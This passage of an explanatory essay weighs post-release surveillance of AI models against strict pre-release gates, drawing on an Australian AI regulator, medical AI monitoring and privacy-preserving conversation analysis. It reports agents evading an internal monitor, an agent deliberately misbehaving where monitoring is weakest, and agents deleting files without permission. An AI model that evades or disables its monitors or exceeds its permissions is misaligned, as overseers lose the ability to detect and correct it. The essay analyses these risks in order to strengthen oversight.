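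Australia has proposed a broader law in response to that breach. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that incidents would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

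White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about safety frameworks. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet detailed the penalties. It has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, though in some cases this commits it only to considering a measure, such as criminal penalties for the worst violations.

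A reporting deadline helps only once the developer knows about the incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI discovered it on August 12, the company would have had to report it by August 27, which would have cut two weeks from the 83 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A law that sets deadlines without requiring developers to look for incidents may even discourage them from looking.

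### Evidence of neglect

Medicine has more experience with surveillance than the AI industry does, but makers of medical AI often neglect it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. That is very low for products that can miss a cancer. The share actually monitored may be higher or lower, because some tools may be monitored without a plan and some plans may not be carried out. The paper also concerns tools that predict or diagnose, not chatbots.

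Where monitoring does happen, Dolin and colleagues describe it as often manual and sporadic. Clinicians check average performance from time to time, and a stable average can hide a decline in one group of patients. The paper proposes two kinds of statistical test instead. One compares the data from before and after release to see whether the patients, the equipment or the relationship between symptoms and disease has changed. The other asks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, τ:

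*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ,

where *M*₀ is the tool's performance before release and *M*₁ its performance now. For example, a hospital might accept a fall in accuracy from 92% to 90% but act on anything larger.

These tests would make it harder to ignore a gradual decline, but the second one requires knowing the right answers. A hospital may not learn whether a scan really showed cancer until months later, if at all. Chatbot developers have a similar problem, because users rarely report that advice was wrong. Monitoring is easier for faults that are visible in the record, such as an agent deleting a file without permission.

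### Privacy, cost and blind spots

Surveillance can intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets, and if every conversation is reviewed, software and sometimes staff will read some of it. The CDC reduced this problem at airports by making its swabs voluntary and anonymous.

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that automatically groups and summarises conversations so that analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. Like tests of aircraft wastewater, these summaries can show what is happening across a group without identifying individuals. But an investigator can't stop a particular spy without identifying the account, so full anonymity would give up one of the main benefits of monitoring.

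Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, since automated review can be cheap and targeted. It matters more for small companies, and for paying the human investigators every system needs. A developer can reduce false alarms by using a less sensitive monitor, but then more failures happen before the monitor detects one.

Models that run outside the developer's view are a more serious problem. When people run published or stolen weights on their own computers, the developer can't see their conversations or ban them. Researchers can still test copies of the model and collect reports from victims, but this surveillance provides warnings without any power to act on them.

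Monitors also miss failures when they are running. METR reported in October 2026 that testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Missed failures are especially worrying if the agent is trying to avoid detection, because it will then misbehave where the monitor is weakest, and a low number of flags would be weak evidence that it is behaving well.

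Even perfect monitoring can't undo some harms. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts but couldn't retrieve the data they had stolen. Someone who obtains instructions for a biological weapon keeps them after losing access to the model.

### Where surveillance can replace a strict gate

Surveillance can replace a strict gate when each failure does limited harm and the developer can see failures and quickly stop them. Suppose each of the 51 failures in the earlier example costs a customer $100. It would make little sense to delay the release for 30 million test conversations to prevent a total loss of $5,100. If each failure could kill thousands of people, even the average of 1.25 failures before the first detection would be intolerable.

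| Risk | Can surveillance replace a strict gate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, flattery, needless refusals | Usually | They are common, and one repair reaches every user, though some vulnerable users may suffer lasting harm first |
| A coding agent that deletes files | Yes, if customers keep backups and limit its permissions | Customers notice the damage and can reverse it |
| Hacking by customers | Only partly | The developer can ban accounts, but victims can't get secrets back |
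| Help with biological weapons | No | A few answers may be enough, and the user keeps them |
| Any severe misuse of a model with published weights | No | The developer can neither see the misuse nor recall the model |
| An agent that can evade or disable its monitor | No | The failure also removes the evidence of it |

For the risks in the last three rows, a developer needs strong evidence before release that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards work. Surveillance is still worth having because that evidence may be wrong, but surveillance can't justify releasing a model on weaker evidence.

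A gradual release can reduce the harm from the other risks. Suppose the developer first offers the model to 1% of its users and reviews all of their conversations. The failure now happens once every ten days, and the developer still detects it after 1.25 failures on average. A five-day repair adds only half a failure on average, so the total is less than two instead of 51. However, the average wait before detection is again 12.5 days. A two-day trial would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the failure, compared with 91% for a 30-day trial.
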